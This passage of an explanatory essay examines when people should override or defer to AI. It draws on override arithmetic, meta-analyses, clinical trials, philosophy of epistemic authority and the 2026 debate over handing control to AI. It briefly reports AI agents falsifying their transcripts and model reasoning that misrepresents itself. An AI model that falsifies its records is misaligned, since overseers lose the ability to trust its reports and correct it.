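where hₒ and aₒ are the person's and the AI's accuracy on the overridden cases. Overriding helps exactly when hₒ is greater than aₒ. Someone who is much worse than the AI overall can therefore still improve its answers, by stepping in only where they know better.

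On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer always produces a right one, so the AI only has to be wrong in more than half of the overridden cases. That is harder than it sounds when the AI is rarely wrong. If the person rejects a share w of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones, overriding helps when

w/r > a/(1 − a).

To improve the results of an AI that is right 90% of the time, a person has to be more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person has to be more than 99 times as likely. The doctor in the example could spot some mistakes, but still made the results worse, because rejecting 30% of the wrong answers and about 8% of the right ones is a ratio of only about 4.

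### A hundred experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, an AI alone, and people working with the AI performed. To compare results across different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

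| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people beat the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, creating something open-ended | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

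AI usually helped people, then, but when the AI was the stronger partner, they would have done better to accept all its answers.

One study in the collection shows the contrast using two tasks with the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI that was 73% accurate on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. They classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, someone who always knew whose answer to use would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. Both tasks left plenty of room for people with the AI to do better than either alone, but they did so only on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

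The results varied widely between experiments. In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams slightly outperformed the better partner working alone, though the difference could be due to chance. The more recent Swedish screening trial also divided the work, with the AI deciding how many radiologists read each scan.

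### Too little reliance, mostly

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured overreliance and underreliance in ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The AI was right 77% of the time. The paper's rounded averages imply roughly the following for every 100 cases.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
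|---|---|---|
| Person had already given the same answer | 56 | 10 |
| Person disagreed, then switched to the AI's answer | 7 | 3 |
| Person disagreed and kept their own answer | 14 | 10 |

People overrode the AI in about 24 cases, and the AI was right in 14 of them, so overriding did more harm than good. People working with the AI got between 73 and 74 cases right, compared with 69 for people alone and 77 for the AI alone.

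When people disagreed with the AI, they rejected 14 right answers and adopted only 3 wrong ones, so underreliance was a much bigger problem than overreliance. The Kenyan clinicians who ignored correct alerts fit the same pattern. But overreliance could easily be the bigger problem elsewhere, for example among people who are too busy to form their own view first.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues recommend instead that a person and the AI answer separately, and that a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer break the tie if they disagree. In their data this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. By the rounded averages above, it would get about 77 cases in 100 right, which only matches the AI alone. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

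This method amounts to a majority vote between two people and an AI. If all three make their mistakes independently and each person is right with probability h, the vote beats the AI when

h/(1 − h) > √(a/(1 − a)).

Two people who are each clearly worse than an AI can still improve on it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, each person has to be right more than 75% of the time. If it is right 99% of the time, each has to be right more than about 91% of the time. In practice, people need to be more accurate than this because they and the AI tend to find the same cases hard. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person backed the first only 47% of the time.

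### Can people learn when to trust it?

The typical experiment in Vaccaro's collection gave people about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and never told them the right answers. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think this explains much of the disappointing result. For *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they re-examined all 74 papers and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the outcomes.

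Teams with outcome feedback did slightly better than the better partner alone (g = 0.12), and teams without it did slightly worse (g = −0.17), but neither effect is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). Perhaps people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe.

This finding is worth following up, but the evidence for it is weak. The 0.30 figure comes from only 24 results, and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. The effect kept the same direction when the researchers added the other known differences to their model one at a time, but they agree that the question needs experiments.

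An earlier pair of experiments did randomise feedback. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, had about 1,500 people predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants gave a probability, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the distance that people moved towards the AI:

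(initial − final) / (initial − AI's).

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI's prediction of 80% and moves to 60% scores 0.5. Some participants also saw a chart of the factors behind the AI's predictions, and some learned the outcome for each couple after predicting it. The table shows how much people's average error fell after they saw the AI's predictions.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
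| No explanation | 14.6% | 18.5% |
| Factors that mattered overall | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| Factors that mattered for this couple | 15.8% | 21.4% |

Feedback clearly increased reliance in both experiments, while explanations had no reliable effect. Feedback also reduced errors, but the reduction was significant in only one experiment. Explanations did not significantly reduce errors in either. Ahn and colleagues found no sign that feedback and explanations worked better together than separately. This is evidence against the pattern in the reanalysis, but a single task with simple charts isn't enough to rule it out.

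Feedback can also lead people to rely too little on an accurate AI. When following the AI had made someone's prediction worse, they relied on it less for the next couple, and their errors grew. Even an AI that is right 90% of the time makes mistakes, and people who rely on it less after each one will lose some of its benefit.

If an AI is better than people on every kind of case they can recognise, even a perfect learner can do no better than accept all its answers, which makes the team exactly as good as the AI. To do better, people have to find a kind of case where the AI is weak, like the patients with the odd symptom in the previous section.

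### Doctors with GPT-4

In 2024 Goh, Gallo and colleagues published a trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those without it, and did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone. The median score was 74% for doctors with conventional resources, such as medical databases and Google, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 could evidently produce information that would have helped the doctors, but they either didn't get it or didn't use it.

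*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a later trial by the same group, used the Grey Matters cases to test doctors on what to do next for a patient. Using GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone. Doctors with GPT-4 averaged 0.9 points below GPT-4 alone, with a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the trial can't show which did better. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case than doctors without GPT-4 and wrote longer answers. Adjusting for answer length reduced their advantage over the other doctors to 3.7 points.

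One explanation for the 2024 result was that the doctors didn't know how to use a chatbot. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 for working with doctors. After the doctor and the AI had each analysed a case, the AI set out where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. The researchers randomised whether the 70 doctors saw the AI's analysis before or after giving their own.

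| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The article's abstract gives 90% for the AI alone.) Both groups did significantly better with the AI than doctors did without it. Neither group beat the AI alone or differed significantly from it.

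Seeing the AI's analysis first may help, but the trial was too small to settle it. Overall scores were 3 points higher when the AI's analysis came first, with an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, were 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

One reason could be that the AI's second opinion wasn't independent of the doctor's. When the AI received only the case, its list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of sampled cases. When it also received the doctor's answers, the figure was 48%, even though it was instructed to ignore them. A doctor who wants an independent view should therefore ask the AI without sharing their own diagnoses.

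Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement on the 2024 trial. They may be right, but about a third of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this one. The 75% baseline also comes from the first answers of doctors who then saw the AI's analysis and answered again. Some of them might have improved just from taking a second look at each case.

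### When patients do the asking

Lay people are less likely than doctors to know which facts about a case matter. In a study by Bean and colleagues at Oxford, published in Nature Medicine in 2026, AI models diagnosed much worse when lay people described a case to them than when given the written case directly.

Robert Wachter, a physician who writes about AI in medicine, takes this as evidence that somebody has to draw the relevant facts out of patients, who usually don't know what is important. Two critics of the study, Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, reply in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) that the participants weren't ill and were relaying someone else's symptoms. One case described the worst headache of the patient's life, but the participant told the AI about a "bad headache". They argue that a person actually having that headache would not have put it so mildly.

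This is a fair objection to that example, but it doesn't invalidate the study. A real patient would describe the pain better but might still not mention a stiff neck or a new medicine because nothing suggested that it mattered. An AI that asks good follow-up questions could fix this, and Emanuel and Baker-Butler cite evidence that some already do. That evidence includes a study in which specialists gave Google's AMIE 97% favourable ratings for drawing out patients' complaints, compared with 50% for physicians, though the patients were actors.

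Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, then a physician who could view the AI's recommendations saw the patient. The AI's recommendations were better than the physicians'. The override formula predicts this result when people reject too much good advice, but some physicians may not have read the advice. If many didn't, the study is better evidence of how clinics present AI advice than of how well doctors judge it.

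Bean's and Zeltzer's results are compatible because a chatbot that relies on a lay person to volunteer the facts is a different system from one that conducts its own interview, even if the same model runs both.

### Losing the ability to check

Reviewing an AI's answers takes skill, and people may lose skills they stop using. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions evidence of such skill loss among endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies. Berger, Analytis and colleagues cite research in which people who relied on GPS learned their surroundings more slowly and less accurately.

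A useful reviewer could become harmful after a modest loss of skill. An improvement in the AI could have the same effect, as these invented figures for yes-or-no questions show.

| | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled reviewer, AI right 90% of the time | 45% | 3% | +1.8 points |
| The same reviewer after losing skill | 20% | 3% | −0.7 points |
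| Skilled reviewer, AI right 95% of the time | 45% | 3% | −0.6 points |

In the last row, the reviewer is as skilled as before, but there are half as many mistakes to catch and slightly more right answers that they could change to wrong ones. This can happen without anyone noticing, because the reviewer will still remember catching real mistakes.

How fast people lose skills in practice is still unclear. In education, some studies found that students learned less when they relied on AI to do the work, while others found benefits when people used it intermittently or tried to solve the problem themselves first. These findings complicate the choice in Everett's trial of whether to show doctors the AI's analysis before or after they answer. Doctors who saw it first scored a little higher, but answering first may better preserve their own judgment. A one-hour session can't show which effect matters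 more over a career.

### The case against human review in medicine

In August 2026 Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla drew on these findings in an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic diseases. They argue that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than the two together, and that the gap will grow because AI is improving while physicians lose skill by depending on it. In their view, having a human correct the AI's errors is therefore "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

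The essay supports its second step with Vaccaro's meta-analysis and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. Medical Economics also reports a comparison with chess, where teams of people and programs were once the strongest players, but programs alone had overtaken the best teams by 2017.

Chess is a poor guide in one respect, because the program has the full position and its human partner has no extra information. A doctor may notice that a patient is confused or smells of alcohol, which can make hₒ greater than aₒ even for a doctor who is worse than the system on average. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Doctors with GPT-4 did much worse than GPT-4 alone in the 2024 trial, but in the two later trials any difference was too small to detect.

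A bigger problem with the essay's first step is that most of the evidence comes from simulations, as its authors acknowledge. Two of them also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to check their choice of studies, though it doesn't affect whether the arithmetic is correct.

Medical organisations disagree with the conclusion. At its annual meeting, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) says that doctors should use AI in ways that preserve their own judgment. The college also wants to prevent doctors from losing skills, according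 to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026).

The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, answered the essay more directly. He objected that some of the cited studies were only simulations, that some contradicted the essay's conclusions, and that most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot, according to 凤凰网's *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired article. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), he adds that practicing medicine involves more than performing a diagnostic test, and doubts that anyone with chest pain wants a language model to treat them in the emergency room.

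Whyte is right about the simulations and right that medicine involves more than the five tasks, but neither point shows that doctors who review an AI's diagnoses will correct more errors than they introduce. Wachter, who thinks the essay neglects much of what doctors do for patients, concedes that on a curated set of facts "we doctors may sometimes get in the way".

A hospital could measure how often its doctors override correct AI diagnoses. It would record every override, wait for later tests to reveal what the patient had, and count how often the doctor was right and how often the AI was. If the AI was right in 70 of the first 100 overrides and the doctors in 25, the hospital would have good reason to restrict overrides, or at least to ask for a second doctor's opinion first. Treatment decisions would be harder to count this way, because nobody observes how the patient would have done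 on the rejected treatment.

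## When a person should defer, and who should decide

Doctors can still disagree with an AI that their hospital forbids them to override. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a stomach bug, while an AI with a much better record than hers diagnoses appendicitis. She could set her own reasons aside and adopt the AI's view, or she could weigh her reasons together with its diagnosis. Philosophers were arguing about this choice before anyone faced it with AI, because people have always had to rely on others who know more.

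### Replacing one's own reasons

*Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) surveys the debate. An epistemic authority is someone substantially better placed than another person to find the truth in some field. If one person is right 80% of the time and the other 78%, the gap is too small to make the first an authority for the second.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a political authority's commands replace reasons that people would otherwise act on. In 2012 Linda Zagzebski extended this idea to belief. On her view, the fact that an authority believes something "replaces my other reasons" instead of adding to them. The doctor could still remember why she suspected a stomach bug, but those reasons would no longer affect what she believed.

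The main support for this view is the track-record argument. Someone who always adopts the authority's view makes no more mistakes than the authority. In Raz's words, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". Someone who sometimes sticks to their own view will usually do worse, as most people do when they override a better system. Zagzebski allows that authority can lapse. If a doctor who used to give sensible advice prescribes 4,000 pills a day, her patient should stop deferring to her.

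### Weighing them instead

Critics reply that an authority can lack a fact that the other person has. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, told him to fly a different way at 5,500 feet, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. That was probably sensible, but Bocheński could not know whether the instructor had considered the reasons for the original plan.

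Katherine Dormandy's objection, which Jäger also describes, is about cases where the doctor and the AI agree. If the doctor had also suspected appendicitis, then on Zagzebski's view she should stop basing that belief on her own examination, although two good reasons usually support a conclusion better than one. Defenders of replacement say that using both reasons may count the same evidence twice, since the AI may also have used the examination findings. Jäger doubts that this argument succeeds, because learning that an authority finds a reason convincing is new information about how good the reason is.

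Jennifer Lackey argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016) that people should neither always replace their own reasons with an authority's judgment nor always add that judgment to their reasons. According to Jäger, she thinks replacement is never right. Jäger himself accepts it for people who know nothing about the question and face a highly reliable authority.

### When the AI says yes and the person says no

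A numerical example shows how much the choice between the two views matters. On a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand, an AI that is right 95% of the time says yes, and a person who is right 70% of the time says no.

The AI says yes in 95% of the cases where yes is correct and 5% of those where it isn't, so its answer multiplies the odds of yes by 0.95/0.05, or 19. The person says no in 30% of the cases where yes is correct and 70% of those where it isn't, which multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.70, or 3/7. If their errors are independent, the odds of yes are

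19 × 3/7 ≈ 8.1 to 1,

which is a probability of about 89%. Over 1,000 such questions, they would do this well:

| | AI right | AI wrong | AI's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 665 | 15 | 97.8% |
| They disagree | 285 | 35 | 89.1% |
| **All questions** | **950** | **50** | **95%** |

Someone who replaces their own reasons with the AI's answer will be 95% confident every time, while someone who correctly weighs their own view against the AI's will be about 98% confident when the two agree and 89% when they don't. Both will give the AI's answer to every question, so the track-record argument doesn't count against correct weighing. The advantage of weighing is that it shows where a second opinion would be most useful. But people often give their own view too much weight, and those who do might be better off just adopting the AI's answer.

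The odds change if the errors are not independent. These figures keep both accuracies the same and vary only how many of the AI's 50 errors the person also makes:

| | AI right when they disagree | Odds for the AI | AI right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person makes none of the AI's errors | 300 of 350 | 6 to 1 | 650 of 650 |
| Errors are independent | 285 of 320 | 8.1 to 1 | 665 of 680 |
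| Person makes 40 of the AI's errors | 260 of 270 | 26 to 1 | 690 of 730 |

With 40 shared errors, the AI is slightly more likely to be right when the person disagrees with it than when they agree. This is because the person's mistakes are then mostly on questions that the AI gets right, while the AI's mistakes tend to be on questions where the two agree. The top row shows that even a person who avoids all of the AI's mistakes should bet on the AI if they know only that the two disagree. Siding with the person requires knowing something about the particular case.

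Evidence that the AI lacked can provide this. Suppose the question is whether a patient has an infection, and the person finds out that the laboratory sent the AI somebody else's results. The AI's answer is then not evidence about this patient. Removing the factor of 19 leaves odds of 3 to 7, or a 70% chance that the answer is no. The person might instead discover a symptom that is 20 times as likely without the infection as with it. If the AI wasn't told about the symptom, it would bring the odds down from 19 to 1 to just under even. If the AI was told, its answer should already reflect the symptom, and the person can't apply the factor of 20 again.

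### Four reasons to hold back

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adapts the weighing view to AI. Lange thinks the objections to replacement are stronger for AI than for human authorities, partly because users may assume that a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. He also says AI systems lack signs of failure such as hesitation and self-doubt. That is less true of current models, which can state their confidence or decline to answer, though those signals are only sometimes reliable.

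Lange's rule is to defer to a system that has shown itself to be more reliable, unless one of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

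The rule works more like replacing the user's own reasons, with exceptions, although Lange presents it as a way of weighing reasons. Unless one of the conditions holds, the user's reasons make no difference to the answer.

None of the conditions requires the user to check the answer itself, which is a strength, but a user may still be unable to apply them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she can safely take two medicines together, and it says yes. She can look for a test of the chatbot on drug interactions, but for a general-purpose chatbot she may find only an overall medical score. She can also search for reports of repeated errors, but she will find them only if someone with more expertise has noticed the errors and published them.

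Disagreement is easier to spot. If her pharmacist disagrees with the chatbot, she can see that something is wrong without understanding the chemistry, though she has to judge whether the pharmacist is comparably reliable. She also knows that she didn't tell the chatbot about her kidney disease, but she may not know that it matters.

When users have something to add, Lange suggests they can ask the system for an updated assessment. The woman could mention every condition she has and ask again, without needing to know which ones are relevant. Supplying facts is better than supplying conclusions, since GPT-4 tended to repeat doctors' diagnoses when they shared them.

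Lange says few current systems will easily meet his standard for deference, and that narrow medical imaging tools come closest. If he is right, his rule doesn't yet require most users to defer. They still have to decide how much weight to give a system that is good but not fully validated, and the odds calculation helps more with that than a list of exceptions does.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

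According to computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018, people are justified in accepting a system's output for a task exactly when the system is reliable for that task. They don't need to know how it works.

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence for reliability. The first is technical, such as a system's accuracy and how well it handles unfamiliar data. The second is whether the system fits the standards of the field. For instance, a program that predicts which patients will cost the most may be a poor guide to which are the sickest. The third is social, and includes audits, incident reports and open criticism by experts.

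The main objection, which philosophers call the generality problem, is old and applies to any theory of this type. Every answer comes from many processes at once, and they differ in reliability. The system in the earlier example is right in 95% of all cases but only 40% of rare ones. Among patients with the odd symptom, who may or may not be rare cases, it is right about 81% of the time. If such a patient turns out to be a rare case, the same diagnosis came from a process that is 95% reliable, one that is 81% reliable and one that is 40% reliable. Under the theory, a person should believe the answer if the process is reliable, but the theory gives no rule for choosing which process to count.

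In practice, users can choose the narrowest group of cases that they can recognise and that has enough data. The doctor can see the symptom, so 81% is the right figure for her until she learns more. This works reasonably well, but the justified degree of belief then depends on what the user knows as well as on the system. It also doesn't specify exactly when a group becomes too small to provide useful data.

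Ferrario and colleagues apply the theory to people working with AI. A patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor and an AI wants to know whether the two are reliable together under the hospital's procedure. Testing either one alone doesn't settle this. Changing the point at which doctors see the AI's advice also changes the procedure, so some of the old evidence may no longer apply.

One piece of evidence that a person and an AI form a reliable team is "complementarity", which means that they make fewer errors together than either would alone. Ferrario and colleagues treat this as a strong sign of reliability, but neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't necessary because a doctor who always accepts a perfect AI's answers is part of a perfectly reliable team, even though the team can't beat the AI. It isn't sufficient because a person who is right 52% of the time and an AI that is right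 54% of the time could reach 57% together and still be nearly useless. Complementarity is also measured on past cases with known answers, so it can't show a doctor whether to accept the advice in front of her.

### How a novice can choose between experts

Evidence of reliability helps only people who can recognise it. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past success.

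Arguments are a weak guide for novices, who can't judge the technical steps and may go by which speaker seems more at ease. They are even weaker with AI, because training on human approval can make a system's wrong answers more persuasive. Agreement among experts is evidence only to the extent that they think independently, as Goldman stressed. Ten followers who repeat whatever their leader says add nothing to the leader's opinion, and ten copies of one model may add very little. Credentials are only as trustworthy as whoever awards them, so they help if a competent regulator has tested the system. Financial interests can bias advice for or against using AI, whether it comes from a company that sells a system or a doctor whose income depends on patients not using one.

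Goldman put the most hope in experts' track records, because novices can sometimes verify what they couldn't have worked out. Few people can calculate when an eclipse will be visible from their town, but anyone there can see whether the sky goes dark. Forecasting records and proof checkers give novices similar evidence about AI. A finance minister choosing between pension reforms could look at how well the system has forecast pension spending. That record is relevant, but forecasting spending is easier than deciding which reform to choose.

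Jäger describes three further checks, from Thomas Grundmann, that need no expertise in the field. A novice can notice that other authorities disagree, that a supposed authority has made a logical mistake, or that a claim has false implications for another subject. The consistency tests for forecasters rely on the same idea. All of these checks can fail. Lackey gives the example of a person raised among extremists, who will choose authorities by the extremists' standards and may never meet a dissenting expert. Lange worries that AI could create similar conditions less visibly, by shaping what its users read. Somebody who gets most of their information through one chatbot, and asks it whether it is reliable, has little independent evidence of its reliability.

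### Believing the AI and deciding otherwise

A person can accept everything an AI says about the facts and still make the decision themselves. Arnon Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), agrees with Zagzebski that an authority's view replaces one's own reasons for belief, but says she overlooks important differences between authority over belief and authority over action. A football player, for example, can obey a referee's decision while thinking it wrong, but can't believe the referee was right while thinking the decision wrong. The referee has the power to decide because of a role that the players accept, so a spectator with better eyesight doesn't have it.

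Decisions also involve aims. Suppose an AI correctly tells a patient that an operation would raise her chance of living another five years from 60% to 70%. She may refuse because recovery would take up most of a year she wants to spend with her grandchildren. She accepts both of the AI's estimates, so she isn't relying on it too little. Judges who release a riskier defendant so that he can keep his job may be making a similar choice. An AI could learn such preferences and accurately predict that the patient would refuse, but its prediction would not count as her decision.

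The people affected by a decision may also need a way to contest it. Suppose a system that awards disability benefits turns down 10,000 people and is right about 99% of them, so it wrongly refuses 100. Having a person review every refusal could easily make things worse. The reviewer would correct more mistakes than they made only if they were more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one, and few reviewers are that accurate. Now suppose that only 400 people appeal: all 100 who were wrongly refused, because they know facts about their lives that the system missed, and 300 of the others. The system is right in only 75% of these cases, so the reviewer helps if they are more than 3 times as likely to overturn a wrong refusal as a right one. Real appeals would separate the two groups less neatly, since some people with good cases would give up. But if appeals are easy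 to make, even a reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can correct some of its mistakes.

### Who answers for the mistakes

In *AI & Global Governance*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that nobody should trust AI. She defines trust as a relationship between peers, which people and AI systems are not. More importantly, she thinks nobody should need to trust AI, because developers can build it so that people can find out what went wrong and hold someone responsible. In 2018, she pointed out that after each death caused by a driverless car, the public learned within a week what the car had detected and why it acted as it did. She wants companies to be liable for damage unless they can show, from records of how they built, tested and monitored the system, that they took proper care.

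Bryson also answers the objection that AI is too complex for accountability. Banks and governments are full of people whose brains are harder to inspect than any software, yet auditors and courts can hold these institutions to account using records of who did what. She opposes treating an AI system as legally responsible for its actions, and calls an AI that took the blame "the ultimate shell company". The law deters people partly because they suffer when they lose money, status or liberty, and an AI would not.

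Her argument about liability is more convincing than her definition of trust, and doesn't depend on it. A court can ask whether a company tested its product even if the court doesn't understand every calculation inside it. Her confidence in records looks more optimistic now, because a language model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached an answer, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified parts of their transcripts. Companies therefore need to keep records that their systems can't alter. Liability also requires somebody to notice the harm. A pedestrian's death is obvious, but people may never find out that a pension reform was the worse of two options.

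Responsibility should also fall on people who had some control. If a hospital forbids a doctor to override an AI, it would be unfair to blame her when the AI is wrong. The same is true if she may override it but has thirty seconds per case and no way to check its answer. Her signature on the decision would then protect the hospital or the developer without making patients safer.

### The dispute of November 2026

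In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much decision-making power people should give to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. She also cited past remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and suggested in a 2024 essay that AI systems might distribute resources in a future economy. But he also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

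Other executives had already objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", Castro (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied on the day the Axios article appeared. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would be no more acceptable if it made decisions faster. He said the reporting had confused AI governing society, which he opposes, with AI completing a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or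 writing software (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by its report. Amodei thinks more autonomy in such tasks is often desirable and "will save a lot of lives", though he would slow or stop some uses, such as AI developing more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

Commentators disagree about whether to believe him. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post didn't address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The remark about life-critical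 cases fits his distinction if he meant tasks like driving, but an economy run by AI fits it badly, although he presented that only as a possibility.

The distinction between completing a task and governing is useful, but many decisions involve both. A self-driving car that chooses when to brake is completing a task, but how much slower all cars should drive to protect pedestrians is a question of government. If the system settles that question while learning to drive, nobody will have voted on it or perhaps even noticed. Bail is even harder to classify, because each decision is a well-defined task, but a system that makes all of them determines a country's policy on jailing people before trial.

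People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. Dean Ball of OpenAI describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will take over running society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Castro reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear, that finance, politics and science could become too complicated for anyone to understand. Parliament might then still vote on every budget without its members understanding what they were voting for.

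Amodei accuses his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of the whole industry. He points out that AI agents already make some decisions whenever they write code, and says that every alternative to a handover he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. He may be too pessimistic, but "humans should stay in control" is not a plan until someone specifies which humans should control which decisions, and how they would judge advice they can't check.

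### The cost of keeping the decision

Keeping people in charge can also lead to more deaths. Mills describes the argument that once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. Its supporters cite self-driving cars. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and AI drivers would kill 400, insisting on human drivers causes 600 additional deaths a year. Public debate will tend to give those 600 deaths too little weight, because the people AI cars would have saved can't be identified, while the people AI cars kill will be known by name.

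This argument is strong where the evidence is good and people agree on the aim. Road deaths are an example, since they are easy to count and almost everyone wants fewer of them. The argument is much weaker for pension reform, where people disagree about who should bear the losses and nobody can observe what the rejected option would have done. A minister who turns down an AI's preferred reform may be making a mistake that harms many people, or may simply give more weight to poor pensioners than the AI's calculation did.

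The argument also supports letting AI drive while people keep the power to stop it. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that an update or a change in conditions makes the AI drivers worse than people, causing 2,000 more deaths a year than human drivers would. If the country can switch back promptly, it loses at most a year or so of safe roads. If it can't, then after about 13 years there would be a 23% chance that the AI drivers had already become worse than people, and from then on they would be expected to kill more people each year than human drivers.

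Switching back also requires people who can still drive. After thirty years of AI driving, most adults might never have learned, so the country would have to keep paying some people to practise.
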